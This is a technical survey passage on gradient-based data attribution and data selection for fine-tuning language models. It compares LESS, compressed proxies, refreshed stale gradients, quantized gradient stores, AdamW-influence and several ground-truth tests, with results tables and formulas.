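|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Pythia-410M | 7.8 | 8.7 | 9.4 | 8.8 | 8.6 |
| Pythia-1B | 12.3 | 12.9 | 11.5 | 17.2 | 13.7 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 27.2 | 27.2 | 28.0 | 30.9 | 35.5 |
| Pythia-12B | 14.9 | 17.7 | 19.4 | 32.6 | 33.2 |
| Llama-2-7B | 52.7 | 48.7 | 53.0 | 51.7 | 54.0 |

Xia and colleagues conclude that even the 14-million-parameter model can select data effectively, although it can't answer any TyDiQA questions. The table gives little support for their conclusion. The model's selections brought no gain over random data for Pythia-6.9B and less than a point for the two smaller models. The gain for Pythia-12B is larger, but random data left that model worse than before fine-tuning (17.4), so the random run may have been unusually bad.

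Pythia-1B is more convincing because its selections beat random data for every Pythia model in the table. Llama-2-7B's selections also worked for Mistral-7B, but the Pythia models' selections did not help Llama-2-7B, so a team would have to test each pairing before relying on it.

In *Influence-Preserving Proxies for Gradient-Based Data Selection in LLM Fine-tuning*, Chen, Qi and colleagues (2026) build a proxy by compressing the target model instead of looking for a smaller model from the same family. Their method, IProX, replaces each large weight matrix $W$ with the product of two thin matrices, $A$ and $B$. For example, a matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while two factors with an inner dimension of 1,024 have 8.4 million in total.

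The standard way to find the factors minimizes the total squared difference between $AB$ and $W$. When Chen and colleagues compressed a small test network this way, its loss stayed fairly stable but its influence scores soon stopped matching the original ones. IProX therefore gives more weight to errors that affect the loss. If $h$ is the layer's input and $\delta$ is the error signal at its output, replacing $W$ changes an example's loss by roughly $\delta^{\top}(AB - W)\,h$. IProX chooses the factors to minimize the average square of this quantity:

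$$\min_{A,B} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left(\delta^{\top}(W - AB)\,h\right)^2\right]$$

This keeps the product accurate in the directions where inputs and error signals are usually large. A second stage briefly trains the proxy to reproduce the target model's gradients, with a penalty that keeps its output probabilities close to the original. The two stages together use 1% of the pool.

Chen and colleagues computed SGD scores for the Dolly dataset without random projection, then fine-tuned each target model on the top 5%. The table gives averages over the usual three benchmarks, with the size of each scoring model in parentheses.

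| Target model | Scored by itself | Small model from the same family | Smallest IProX proxy | Largest IProX proxy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 49.1 | 47.4 (1B) | 47.5 (1.3B) | 49.0 (2.5B) |
| Gemma3-4B | 45.2 | 44.1 (1B) | 45.7 (1.6B) | 47.1 (3B) |
| Qwen3-4B | 64.7 | 63.8 (1.7B) | 64.2 (1.5B) | 65.3 (3.1B) |
| Qwen2-7B | 61.2 | 59.1 (1.5B) | 60.4 (3.3B) | 61.6 (5.8B) |

For Llama-3.2-3B, scoring took about 90 minutes with the full model, 40 with the ready-made 1B model and 43 to 51 with IProX, including the time to build the proxy. The largest proxy therefore took about half as long as the full model, with almost no loss of accuracy. The smallest proxy was only 0.2 points better than the 1B model and was no faster. For the other model families, the smallest proxy did better than the ready-made model by 0.4 to 1.5 points, but it was also larger in every family except Qwen3.

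For three of the four families, data chosen by the largest proxy gave better results than data chosen by the target model. Chen and colleagues suggest that smaller models sometimes find data that generalizes better. Closer imitation of the target model's scores can't explain this advantage. Either those scores are not the best guide to downstream performance, or differences of one or two points are within the noise. It is hard to tell which because the averages are reported without standard deviations.

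### Computing fewer gradients

LESS computes four gradients for every candidate, at checkpoints that may not be very different from one another. In *Refreshing LESS, Selecting Better* (September 2026), Su, Zhang and Zhang measured how quickly the gradients go out of date. They saved candidate gradients from step 80 of a warmup run and compared them with new validation gradients from step 120. In seven settings, with Qwen3-4B and Llama-3.2-1B and pools of 10,000 examples, the resulting scores had a rank correlation of between 0.952 and 0.991 with fully recomputed scores.

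Those correlations understate the risk of using old gradients. The top 10% by the stale scores missed between 10% and 22% of the examples that belonged there. Most of the pool is far from the cutoff, so a correlation over the whole pool is a poor measure of mistakes at the top.

Su and colleagues therefore recompute gradients for the 30% of candidates with the highest stale scores, and use a straight-line fit to put the remaining scores on the same scale. To see why this can work, let $\tau$ be the lowest up-to-date score in the true top 10%, and suppose that every adjusted stale score is within $\varepsilon$ of the up-to-date score. Then every example in the true top 10% has an adjusted stale score of at least $\tau - \varepsilon$, so recomputing every score at or above that threshold recovers the selection exactly. Recomputing 30% was enough to do this in all seven settings.

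Over four checkpoints, this takes one full set of gradients and three partial ones, or 1 + 3 × 0.3 = 1.9 gradients per candidate instead of 4. Su and colleagues tested such a chain on one longer warmup run, and it recovered at least 97.9% of the top 1,000 at every checkpoint. Applied to LESS, the same saving would reduce the total from 4.4 passes to 2.3, compared with 4 for training on everything.

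The method is less reliable early in training. Reusing gradients from step 40 at step 120, without a refresh, recovered only 57% to 77% of the top 1,000. But the refreshed candidates have both an old and a new score, so a team can compare the two without computing more gradients, and recompute more of the pool if they disagree.

The loss of accuracy after training was larger than expected from these overlaps. Su and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B on examples selected for GSM8K from a pool that was half GSM8K and half Dolly, with quotas for each source and for prompt length.

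| Selection | GSM8K accuracy |
|---|---:|
| Random | 38.9% |
| Quotas, 30% of gradients refreshed | 51.0% |
| Quotas, all gradients recomputed | 55.3% |

Repeated training on identical data gave results with a standard deviation of 4.25 points, so the 4.3-point loss could be mostly chance. However, when Su and colleagues retrained the models with new seeds, the refreshed selections again did worse, by an average of 4.9 and 7.5 points in the two pairs they compared, which makes a real loss more likely. The quotas may explain it, because they force the selection to include Dolly examples with fairly low scores, many of which the refresh had left out of date. Refreshing the top 30% within each group raised the overlap with full recomputation to at least 99% for GSM8K, but Su and colleagues did not train models on those selections.

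**Scoring part of the pool.** Another way to compute fewer gradients is to skip candidates that are unlikely to score well. *ClusterUCB* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) sorts the pool into 150 clusters with similar gradients, since examples with similar gradients should have similar influence. It scores a few candidates from each cluster, then keeps drawing from the cluster with the highest sum of mean score and standard deviation. Adding the standard deviation favors clusters that may contain a few excellent examples even if their average is ordinary.

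They stopped after scoring 20% of the pool and selected the best quarter of those candidates, which is 5% of the pool. On four benchmarks, Llama-2-7B averaged 36.8 with this selection and 36.3 with full LESS. Scoring a random 20% and keeping the best quarter gave 34.6, so the clusters helped find good candidates. But the 20% doesn't include the clustering, which needs a gradient for every candidate at one early checkpoint. Adding 20% of the pool at each of four further checkpoints brings the total to about 1.8 passes, close to the total for refreshing stale gradients.

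### Shrinking the gradient store

Storage is a small part of the resources LESS uses, but it grows with the pool, and 100 million candidates would take up 6.6 terabytes. *QLESS* (Ananta, Adilazuarda and colleagues, 2025) saves each of the 8,192 numbers in a vector with fewer bits. It divides the vector by its largest absolute entry, scales it to the available range and rounds to whole numbers. The range is −127 to 127 with 8 bits and only −1 to 1 with 2 bits. With a single bit, it keeps only the sign.

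They repeated the LESS experiments with five models, including Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B. A random 5% of the pool gave an average accuracy of 59.2.

| Bits per number | Size of store (GB) | Average accuracy |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 16 | 16.5 | 61.3 |
| 8 | 8.3 | 61.3 |
| 4 | 4.1 | 61.0 |
| 2 | 2.1 | 60.3 |
| 1 | 1.0 | 61.3 |

(The 16.5 GB here and the 17.7 GB in LESS are about the same amount of data, counted in binary and decimal gigabytes.)

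Quantizing projected gradients to 1 bit apparently works better than quantizing them to 2 bits, because 2-bit quantization turns most entries into zeros. With 2 bits, an entry rounds to zero unless its magnitude is at least half that of the largest entry. The entries roughly follow a bell curve, and the largest of 8,192 such values is usually about four standard deviations from zero, so all entries within two standard deviations, about 95% of the vector, become zero. The 1-bit version has no zero value, so every entry still contributes.

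Signs also preserve angles well. If the angle between two vectors is $\theta$, the signs of their random projections agree with probability $1 - \theta/\pi$. This probability rises as the angle shrinks, so the ranking stays the same apart from noise. For cosines near zero, 8,192 signs are about as noisy as an ordinary projection to 3,300 numbers, which would take more than six times the space. By the same calculation, the 2-bit version is only about as accurate as an ordinary projection to 550 numbers.

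Ananta and colleagues tried a different rounding rule for low precision, which scales by the average absolute entry instead of the largest. For Llama-2-7B, it raised the 2-bit result from 47.3 to 48.1. Differences this small are hard to interpret, though, because the unrounded store scored 47.8 in the same comparison and the 8-bit store scored 48.6. Rounding can't make the scores more accurate, so at least some of these differences must be due to chance.

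Ananta and colleagues acknowledge that QLESS does not reduce the 48 hours of gradient computation. They also tried storing the model's weights in 4 bits during scoring. For Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced memory use from 35.4 to 26.1 GB and changed average accuracy by less than a point at every level of gradient precision.

**Keeping some components of the model.** A program could also avoid projection by keeping the gradients of only a few weight matrices. Hinterleitner, Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *Select or Project?*, compared this approach with projection on a 1.2-billion-parameter OLMo model with 113 matrices. They paraphrased 988 training examples and tested whether, among five candidates with similar wording, the original had the gradient closest to that of its paraphrase. A greedy search added the matrix that most improved the success rate at each step.

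For paraphrases, the full gradient found the original 99.3% of the time, and a selection with less than 5% of the parameters reached 99.8%. The second test was harder because the model wrote its own answer to each paraphrased question. The full gradient succeeded 21.8% of the time, hardly better than the 20% expected from guessing, while the best selection reached about 36%. The search maximized success on the same examples used to measure it, so these gains are probably too optimistic.

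Selecting components took about 4 GPU-hours, and the projections took more than 900. This comparison doesn't apply to LESS, because Hinterleitner and colleagues projected the gradients to 1% and 5% of their original size, and even 1% is 12 million numbers, about 1,500 times as many as LESS keeps. Their selection was also quick because it saved only the dot products between particular pairs of examples, which can't be reused for a new target task. Reuse would require storing the selected gradients themselves, and 5% of this model's parameters is 60 million numbers per example.

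Projection also reproduced the similarities between full gradients more closely than selection did, so it is the safer choice for approximating the influence score. Selection may still be useful as a first step, and LESS does something similar by training LoRA matrices only in the attention layers.

### Avoiding full gradients

Liu, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *dattri-LLM*, describe a library that can compute exact dot products between gradients without building the gradients, using the same kind of shortcut as In-Run Data Shapley. For each token $t$, it saves the input to a layer, $a_t$, and the error signal at the layer's output, $\delta_t$. The dot product of two examples' gradients is then a sum over all pairs of tokens:

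$$g \cdot g' = \sum_{t} \sum_{s} (a_t \cdot a'_s)(\delta_t \cdot \delta'_s)$$

Comparing two 100-token examples by token pairs takes about 82 million multiplications for a layer with 4,096 inputs and 4,096 outputs, while building both gradients first takes 3.4 billion. The advantage shrinks as examples get longer, because the number of token pairs grows with the square of the length. It also shrinks when each gradient is used in many comparisons, because the program builds it only once. The library estimates how much computation each method needs for each layer and uses the one that needs less.

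Across several attribution methods, the library processed on average 3.2 times as many examples per second as its fastest competitor, and it could handle models of up to 110 billion parameters on four H200 GPUs. The benchmark did not include LESS, which gets a smaller benefit from the shortcut because the Adam direction requires squaring every entry of the gradient. The library does include a version of LESS, and Liu and colleagues give the standard Adam formula, with $\epsilon$ outside the square root. The library can also save gradients during an ordinary training run and reuse them for new targets.

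*Train on Validation (ToV)* does without gradients for individual candidates altogether. It relies on the symmetry of the dot product. Under SGD, a step on candidate $z$ lowers the validation loss by about $\eta \, g' \cdot g$, and a step on the validation set lowers the loss of $z$ by exactly the same estimate. So instead of training on each candidate and measuring the validation loss, a program can train once on the validation set and measure how much each candidate's loss falls:

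$$\ell_{\text{val}}(\theta) - \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta - \eta g) \;\approx\; \eta \, g' \cdot g \;\approx\; \ell(z; \theta) - \ell(z; \theta - \eta g')$$

In the two-parameter model, a step on the validation set at a learning rate of 0.01 lowers both parameters by 0.01. Candidate A's loss then falls by about 0.04 and candidate B's by 0.01, matching their influence scores. The symmetry also holds for Adam if the scaling is frozen and momentum is left out, because the scaling can apply to either gradient.

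The method trains a base model on a small random part of the pool. After each of four epochs, it trains a copy on the validation set at a tenth of the learning rate and compares the two models' losses on every remaining candidate. It then averages the results across epochs. One version of the score uses the fall in loss. Another uses the absolute change in loss for each token, so an example can score highly even if its loss rose. This second version therefore measures relevance more than influence.

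The program needs only forward passes over the pool and doesn't project or store gradients. This saves memory and simplifies the software, but it may not save much computation. With LoRA, a forward pass takes about half the computation of a combined forward and backward pass, so two forward passes per candidate in each of four epochs take about as much as the four scoring passes in LESS. A new target task needs another forward pass over the pool for every epoch, while LESS can reuse its stored gradients.

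In tests with Llama-3-8B and a pool of 36,864 examples, the method usually led to a lower test loss than LESS. The main results used selections of half high-scoring and half random examples, and measured loss instead of accuracy. The validation set had 1,024 examples, far more than the nine that LESS used for TyDiQA. With nine examples and the same batch size of 16, an epoch of training on the validation set would be a single small step, which might change the candidates' losses too little to rank them reliably.

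## How closely scores match the measured effect on the loss

Ding and colleagues found that an Adam-based score can predict the effect of a single step almost perfectly. But a fine-tuning run has hundreds of steps, and someone choosing data cares about the final model. Trajectory-specific leave-one-out measures an example's effect on that model by dropping the example from one step and repeating the rest of the run.

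Deng and colleagues used this measure to test two formulas that follow an example's effect to the end of training. SGD-influence is an efficient version of Hara and colleagues' formula, and AdamW-influence is a new version for models trained with AdamW.

### Following one change through a run

Suppose the altered run drops example $z$ at step $s$. Its parameters then differ from the original run's by the update that $z$ would have contributed. Call this difference $\delta$. Under SGD, and leaving out the division by batch size, it starts and develops as follows:

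$$\delta_{s+1} = \eta_s \, \nabla \ell(z; \theta_s), \qquad \delta_{t+1} = (I - \eta_t H_t)\, \delta_t$$

Here $H_t$ is the Hessian of the batch loss at step $t$. The predicted rise in the final validation loss is $\nabla \ell_{\text{val}}(\theta_T) \cdot \delta_T$.

TracIn and LESS leave out the factors $(I - \eta_t H_t)$, which amounts to assuming that the difference survives unchanged to the end.

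The Hessian of a language model is too large to compute, so the efficient version, which comes from Wang, Song and colleagues, builds an approximation from the gradients of the $b$ examples in each batch:

$$\delta_{t+1} = \delta_t - \frac{\eta_t}{b} \sum_{j=1}^{b} (g_j \cdot \delta_t)\, g_j$$

Training on later examples shrinks the parameter difference, and an example shrinks it more if its gradient overlaps more with what remains. In the two-parameter model, candidate A has gradient (4, 0), so dropping it at a learning rate of 0.01 leaves a difference of (0.04, 0). One later step on an example like A reduces this to (0.0336, 0), or 84% of its original size, and ten such steps reduce it to 17%. Steps on examples like B, which has gradient (0, 1), do not change it.

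A program can avoid repeating this calculation for every example by working backward from the last step, building up one matrix that combines the effects of all later steps, and applying that matrix to each example's gradient.

### Carrying the change through Adam's averages

Under AdamW, dropping an example also changes the two running averages, which go on affecting later updates. Deng and colleagues therefore remove the example from the batch gradient and track three differences: one in the parameters and one in each average. Let $g_z$ be the example's gradient and $g_s$ the gradient of its batch. The averages initially change by

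$$\dot m_s = -(1-\beta_1)\, g_z, \qquad \dot v_s = -2(1-\beta_2)\, g_s\, g_z$$

where the dots mark first-order changes and all products of gradients work entry by entry. At later steps, the example is no longer in the batch, but the parameters differ by $\delta_t$, so the batch gradient differs by about $H_t \delta_t$. This feeds back into both averages:

$$\dot m_t = \beta_1 \dot m_{t-1} + (1-\beta_1) H_t \delta_t, \qquad \dot v_t = \beta_2 \dot v_{t-1} + 2(1-\beta_2)\, g_t\, (H_t \delta_t)$$

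The parameters then change according to

$$\delta_{t+1} = (1-\eta_t\lambda)\,\delta_t - \eta_t \left( \frac{\dot{\hat m}_t}{\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon} - \frac{\hat m_t \, \dot{\hat v}_t}{2\sqrt{\hat v_t}\,(\sqrt{\hat v_t}+\epsilon)^2} \right)$$

The first fraction is the effect of momentum. With $\beta_1 = 0.9$, the step that uses an example applies only a tenth of its gradient. If the scaling stays about the same, momentum applies about 65% of the gradient within ten steps and 90% within 22. The second fraction is the effect of the scaling. If the example's gradient for a parameter has the same sign as the batch's, dropping the example reduces the average of squared gradients, which makes later steps on that parameter slightly larger.

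Tracking three differences takes about three times the memory and computation of SGD-influence. It also rules out random projection, which would mix parameters that Adam scales separately. Deng and colleagues instead use only a random subset of the parameters. For language models, they average the scores from ten such subsets.

### Rank correlations with the measured effect

Deng and colleagues trained two small classifiers on handwritten digits, continued GPT-2's pretraining on Wikipedia text, and fine-tuned Llama 3.2-1B on 512 examples from Alpaca, a set of general instructions. In each setting, they measured the true effect of 200 images or 50 text examples and compared the resulting ranking with the one each formula predicted. For Llama, the validation data came from SAMSum, a set of chat conversations to summarize, so the target task differed from the tasks in the training examples.

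| Model trained with AdamW | Learning rate | AdamW-influence | SGD-influence |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Fully connected digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.205 | 0.075 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.786 | 0.715 |
| Convolutional digit classifier | 10⁻³ | 0.090 | 0.015 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.791 | 0.526 |
| GPT-2 | 10⁻⁴ | 0.734 | 0.372 |
| | 10⁻⁵ | 0.842 | 0.480 |
| Llama 3.2-1B | 6 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.276 | 0.156 |
| | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.342 | 0.197 |
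| | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.665 | 0.330 |

AdamW-influence did better in every row, and for Llama it roughly doubled the correlation. When the researchers trained the digit classifiers with SGD instead, SGD-influence did better. On the fully connected classifier, at a learning rate of 10⁻³, its correlation was 0.707, compared with 0.047 for AdamW-influence. The gains therefore come from matching the formula to the optimizer. This supports the Adam score in LESS more directly than LESS's own accuracy results do.

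If scores and true effects both follow bell curves, and the effects of individual examples add up, then choosing the top 5% of examples by score captures a share of the best possible gain roughly equal to the correlation between scores and effects. For Llama, AdamW-influence would capture a little over a quarter of that gain at the highest learning rate and about two thirds at the lowest.

The Llama runs also trained the model unusually lightly. With 512 examples and a batch size of 8, they lasted 64 steps. The learning rate was set to rise over the first 100 steps, so it would have reached less than two thirds of its stated value by the end. The LESS runs on a 5% subset lasted more than 400 steps, which gives errors much longer to build up.

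None of these correlations covers LESS. Deng and colleagues cite the method but don't compare its cosine scores with leave-one-out, and they use TracIn only in their selection experiments. A cosine would probably agree less well with the measured effects because it discards gradient size, though that wouldn't necessarily make it worse for selection. Liu and colleagues include both LESS and AdamW-influence in their library, so comparing them should be fairly easy.

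### Where the error comes from

Deng and colleagues divide the error into three kinds:

- Configuration error arises when the formula describes a different training procedure from the real one. The wrong optimizer is the main case. A mismatch in the batches, data order or learning-rate schedule would also count, but a program can avoid those by replaying the training log.
- Algorithm error comes from the formula's own approximations, mainly treating each update as a straight line.
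- System error comes from rounding and from GPU operations that give slightly different results each time. It affects the leave-one-out measurements too, so a better formula can't remove it.

Deng and colleagues measured how much the error shrank on the fully connected digit classifier when they replaced SGD-influence with AdamW-influence. Most of the remaining error was in the predicted parameter change. System error and the curvature of the validation loss between the two final models added little. The optimizer's share of the total error grew at lower learning rates and toward the end of training, which they interpret as evidence that matching the optimizer matters more in those conditions. The rank correlations support this for Llama, but for the digit classifier the two formulas differed most at a learning rate of 10⁻³, which is fairly high.

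A higher learning rate makes each update larger, which moves the parameters further from the point where the linear approximation is accurate. Each later step adds more error. In the GPT-2 experiments, doubling the number of 256-token text blocks from 512 to 1,024 also doubled the number of steps, from 48 to 96. At a learning rate of 10⁻⁴, this lowered the correlation for AdamW-influence from 0.672 to 0.327. At 10⁻⁵, the correlation fell only from 0.810 to 0.785. On the digit classifiers, the formula ranked the examples within a batch almost perfectly when only a few training steps remained, even at the highest of the three learning rates.

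The linear approximation may not explain all of the algorithm error. The error it causes should disappear as the learning rate approaches zero, and on the fully connected classifier the correlation rose to 0.948 at 10⁻⁶. On the convolutional classifier, however, the correlation was 0.791 at 10⁻⁵ and 0.767 at 10⁻⁶. The researchers used only a random subset of that network's parameters, which is a likely reason the correlation didn't rise further. The same problem could affect the Llama results.

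The gradient-based approximation of the Hessian is another possible source of error. If a model chooses between two tokens and gives the correct one a probability of 0.99, the curvature of the loss with respect to the difference between their logits is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The approximation uses the squared gradient, 0.01² = 0.0001, which is about a hundred times too small. This makes later training on well-learned examples appear to erase less of the effect of earlier examples than it does.

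**An error estimate for each example.** Measuring the error directly would require rerunning training, so Deng and colleagues derive a proxy from quantities in the original run. At step $t$, the new error in parameter $i$ is roughly proportional to

$$\eta_t \left( \frac{\lVert \delta_t \rVert^2}{\sqrt{\hat v_{t,i}}} + \frac{[H_t \delta_t]_i^2}{\hat v_{t,i}} \right)$$

The first term accounts for how the curvature of the loss varies with the parameters, and would also exist under SGD. The second comes from the squared gradients in Adam's denominator. Both grow with the square of $\delta_t$, so an example that moves the parameters twice as far has about four times the error. The proxy adds these errors over the remaining steps and ignores how later updates would shrink them. The proxy needs one Hessian-vector product per step, in addition to the quantities that AdamW-influence already tracks.

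In four tests on digit classifiers, each covering all 4,992 training images, the proxy's ranking of examples by error size had a correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the actual ranking. That is a good result for a formula that needs no retraining, but much of it could come from gradient size, since examples with large gradients tend to have large errors. Comparing the proxy with gradient size alone would show how much the rest of the formula adds. The proxy also estimates error in the parameters, which may not affect the validation loss.

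### Selecting data by looking a few steps ahead

Since predictions over fewer steps are more accurate, Deng and colleagues tried selecting data during training by predicting only $K$ steps ahead. At each step, their method draws a batch of candidates, predicts how much including each one would lower the validation loss $K$ steps later, and trains on the best. With $K = 0$, the prediction covers only the immediate update. At the other extreme, it covers the rest of training, which offline selection approximates by scoring examples over a complete run and then retraining from scratch.

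A longer horizon accounts for more of how later steps change an example's effect, but the prediction is less accurate. On digits, the best of four horizons was 5 steps at a learning rate of 10⁻², 10 at 10⁻³ and 25 at 10⁻⁴. The best horizon was longer at lower learning rates, as the error analysis predicts. Because 25 was the longest horizon tested, the best horizon at 10⁻⁴ could be longer.

For Llama 3.2-1B, the researchers selected training examples from 1% of Tulu 3, a large instruction dataset, with 16 TyDiQA questions as the validation set. They kept 50% or 80% of the candidates at each step. The table gives perplexity ($e$ raised to the average loss) on the TyDiQA test set, so lower is better.

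| Method | All parameters, keep 50% | All parameters, keep 80% | LoRA, keep 50% | LoRA, keep 80% |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| TracIn, offline | 2.152 | 2.175 | 1.955 | 1.910 |
| SGD-influence, during training | 2.029 | 2.055 | 1.810 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, offline | 1.957 | 1.939 | 1.868 | 1.872 |
| AdamW-influence, during training | 1.886 | 1.933 | 1.764 | 1.859 |

Selecting during training with AdamW-influence gave the lowest perplexity in every column. Its lead over the next-best method was within the variation between runs when it kept 80% of the examples, but was more convincing at 50%. With LoRA and a 50% budget, SGD-influence during training did better than AdamW-influence offline, so using the right optimizer didn't always matter more than using a short horizon.

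The comparison leaves out random selection, so it ranks the methods without showing whether any of them does better than chance. It also slightly favors selection during training, because the researchers chose that method's horizon by validation performance. To look ahead, the program needs later batches that it has not selected yet, and the published pseudocode doesn't specify which ones to use. The learning rate for training all the parameters was 4 × 10⁻⁵, almost seven times the highest rate at which the researchers measured correlations for Llama. If the trend in those correlations continues at higher rates, long-range predictions at 4 × 10⁻⁵ would be poor, which is consistent with the success of a two-step horizon.

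### Tests that ask which examples are relevant

Leave-one-out takes so much computation that most studies use a different ground truth. Li and colleagues, for example, checked whether the top-scoring training example came from the same class as the test example. They used three datasets of 1,000 examples each, with classes for five emotions, ten kinds of sentence transformation and ten kinds of arithmetic problem. They tested the dot product, LiSSA, DataInf (a faster approximation of the influence function) and the similarity between hidden states, which are the vectors a model computes internally as it processes text.

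| Model | Method | Emotions | Transformations | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Llama-2-7B | Dot product | 26.7% | 14.0% | 98.0% |
| | DataInf | 33.2% | 39.0% | 99.0% |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 88.5% | 100% | 100% |
| Mistral-7B | Dot product | 43.8% | 54.0% | 94.0% |
| | DataInf | 35.5% | 32.0% | 96.0% |
| | Hidden-state similarity | 92.2% | 100% | 100% |

If the classes are equally common, guessing would give 20% for emotions and 10% for the other two datasets. On Llama-2-7B, the dot product was therefore only slightly better than guessing in two of the three tests.

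A training example may lower the loss on a test example from a different class. A sentence labeled "joy", for instance, teaches the model to answer with a single emotion word, which may help it label a sad sentence too. The researchers partly addressed this by fine-tuning on the examples each method chose. The gradient-based choices led to lower accuracy than the hidden-state ones on emotions and transformations, and to about the same accuracy on arithmetic. These accuracies reflect the whole training set, so they don't show how accurately each score predicted the effect of its example.

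Gradient size may explain some of the failures. In another test by Li and colleagues, 20 harmful examples made up about 8% of the training data, and the task was to find them from the model's harmful answers. The dot product succeeded 0.1% of the time with Llama-2-7B, far below the 8% expected from guessing. That could happen if a few harmless examples with very large gradients ranked first almost every time. Li and colleagues didn't normalize the gradients, so their results are weak evidence about cosine scores.

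They offer three explanations for the poor performance of influence functions:

One argument is that the Hessian has low rank, meaning that the loss curves in only a few directions, so its inverse after damping is close to a constant multiple of the identity. The influence function would then rank examples much like the dot product. This approximation fails in the directions where the loss does curve. With a damping of 0.1, the inverse is 10 in a flat direction but about 0.1 in a direction with curvature 10. The error matters because training gradients tend to lie in the curved directions. The argument also doesn't explain why both kinds of gradient score did worse than hidden states.

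The accuracy of gradient-based scores was unstable as fine-tuning progressed, while hidden-state similarity did well throughout. Gradients become small and erratic once a model fits its data, which plausibly explains the instability. This is more a reason to score with earlier checkpoints, as LESS does, than to avoid gradients.

Fine-tuning moved the parameters a distance of 0.13 on both harmless and harmful data, but only the harmful data made the model comply with most harmful requests. Li and colleagues conclude that parameter changes don't reliably indicate changes in behavior. But influence scores also depend on the direction of the change. If the validation gradient is (1, 1), a small step in the direction (−1, −1) lowers the validation loss, while an equal step in the direction (1, −1) has no first-order effect.

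How well hidden-state similarity works also depends on the test. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B on invented facts, such as a made-up function that always returns the same value. The ground truth for each fact was the set of documents that stated it. They worded the test questions differently from the documents and, in some versions, added irrelevant documents worded like the questions. Hidden-state similarity was weak throughout. Most gradient methods, including dot products and cosines, also did badly, but BM25, a standard search method that matches words, did well because the invented names were distinctive.

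Part of the problem was the usual loss, whose gradient contains a factor of $1 - p$, where $p$ is the probability the model gives a token. A token predicted with 99% confidence therefore contributes very little. Yu and colleagues removed this factor by taking the gradient of $-\log\frac{p}{1-p}$ instead. They also scored each document by its ten highest-scoring tokens. In one test with 50 documents per fact, a dot product with neither change found 1% of the right documents. It found 35% with the new loss alone, 30% with the top ten tokens alone, and 100% with both.

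The new loss is not necessarily better for choosing training data. The goal in these tests is to find the documents that taught the model a fact, while a dot product estimates the effect of another training step on a document now. If the model already predicts a token confidently, further training on it has little effect, so the estimate should include the factor of $1 - p$.

Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026), in *Under the Influence*, checked their ground truth by retraining. They pretrained GPT-2-style models on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained other models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They kept the test questions that only the model with the full data got right, and counted how many of the ten highest-ranked training sentences came from the removed set.

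The best gradient-based methods reached 86% for sentences such as "There are few cars", but only 30% for reflexives such as "The boy hurt himself", on which BM25 had a perfect score. For facts, they reached 35% with one corpus and 26% with another. Gradient similarity without a curvature correction was the weakest of the three gradient-based methods overall, and K-FAC, which approximates the Hessian layer by layer, was the most consistent.

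Some of the apparent mistakes may be useful training examples. "The boy hurt his knee" contains no reflexive, but it could still help a model learn that "himself" goes with "boy". The check is also less certain for facts. In the 5.6-billion-token corpus, the model trained without the supporting sentences got 52 facts wrong that the full model got right, but its accuracy was only 3.7 points lower, a net loss of about 22 facts. It must therefore have got around 30 facts right that the full model got wrong. Sindlinger and colleagues attribute these gains to less competition between possible answers, but they trained each model with only one seed, so some of the gains and losses could be variation between runs.

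They also used cosine scores and found that 22% of the top sentences for facts in the Wikipedia model were fragments such as "Buenos Aires, October 23." They blame normalization, which gives a single name more weight in a very short text. LESS uses normalization to stop short answers from dominating, so normalization may only replace one kind of length bias with another.

### Retraining on random halves of the data

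Removing large random groups of training examples gives a ground truth that does measure changes in the model's output. In *Better Training Data Attribution via Better Inverse Hessian-Vector Products*, Wang, Nguyen and colleagues (2025) trained models on 100 random halves of each dataset, using several seeds per half to reduce noise. For GPT-2, this took 1,000 fine-tuning runs. They then added up the scores of the examples in each half and checked whether the totals predicted which halves gave better results on a test example.

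ASTRA computes the influence function more accurately. LiSSA solves for the inverse Hessian through repeated small corrections, and can need thousands of them because progress is slow in directions with little curvature. ASTRA uses a quick layer-by-layer approximation to take larger steps in those directions, and usually converges within a few hundred corrections. The rank correlation between its scores and the results of retraining was around 0.5 in many settings, and averaging scores from several trained models often raised it to 0.6. For a convolutional image classifier, the averaged scores reached 0.6, compared with 0.25 for the layer-by-layer approximation alone.

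Stopping LiSSA too early could also explain why Li and colleagues found that influence functions and plain dot products performed almost identically. Stopping after $J$ corrections of size $\alpha$ has about the same effect as adding $1/(\alpha J)$ to the damping, and with enough damping, the influence function turns into a plain dot product. Wang and colleagues found that the low-curvature directions, which this extra damping suppresses, were essential for good predictions.

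Correlations from random halves aren't directly comparable with those from leave-one-out. A half contains thousands of examples, so errors in individual scores can cancel out in the total. The random-halves test is also a weak measure of how well a method ranks the top 5%, since every half contains examples from the whole range of scores.

### How far the straight-line approximation holds

AdamW-influence requires the linear approximation to be accurate only over the small distance between two runs that differ by one example, while LESS requires gradients to stay similar over the much larger distance between its warmup run and the final run.

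*Linearization Explains Fine-Tuning in Large Language Models* (2026) derives an upper bound on the distance between a fine-tuned model and its linear approximation, but cites earlier results showing that fine-tuning doesn't always behave linearly. In *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution*, Zhang, Duan and Zhang (2026) report approximation errors of at most 1.8% for four models with between 7 and 34 billion parameters. They took gradients with respect to the prompt and changed the worked examples in it while keeping the model's weights fixed, so these errors don't show how linear fine-tuning is. The errors are also relative to the model's whole output, so if a new prompt changes the output by 2%, an error of 1% is half of that change.

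In a separate experiment, Zhang and colleagues trained the weights of a small transformer on modular arithmetic. They fitted a model that predicts the result of retraining by adding up a fixed contribution from each group of training data. As training with SGD increased the curvature of the loss, the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual results of retraining fell to 0.01. The correlation stayed fairly stable with two training methods that limit curvature. Adding up individual contributions can therefore fail even when they come from retraining rather than gradients.

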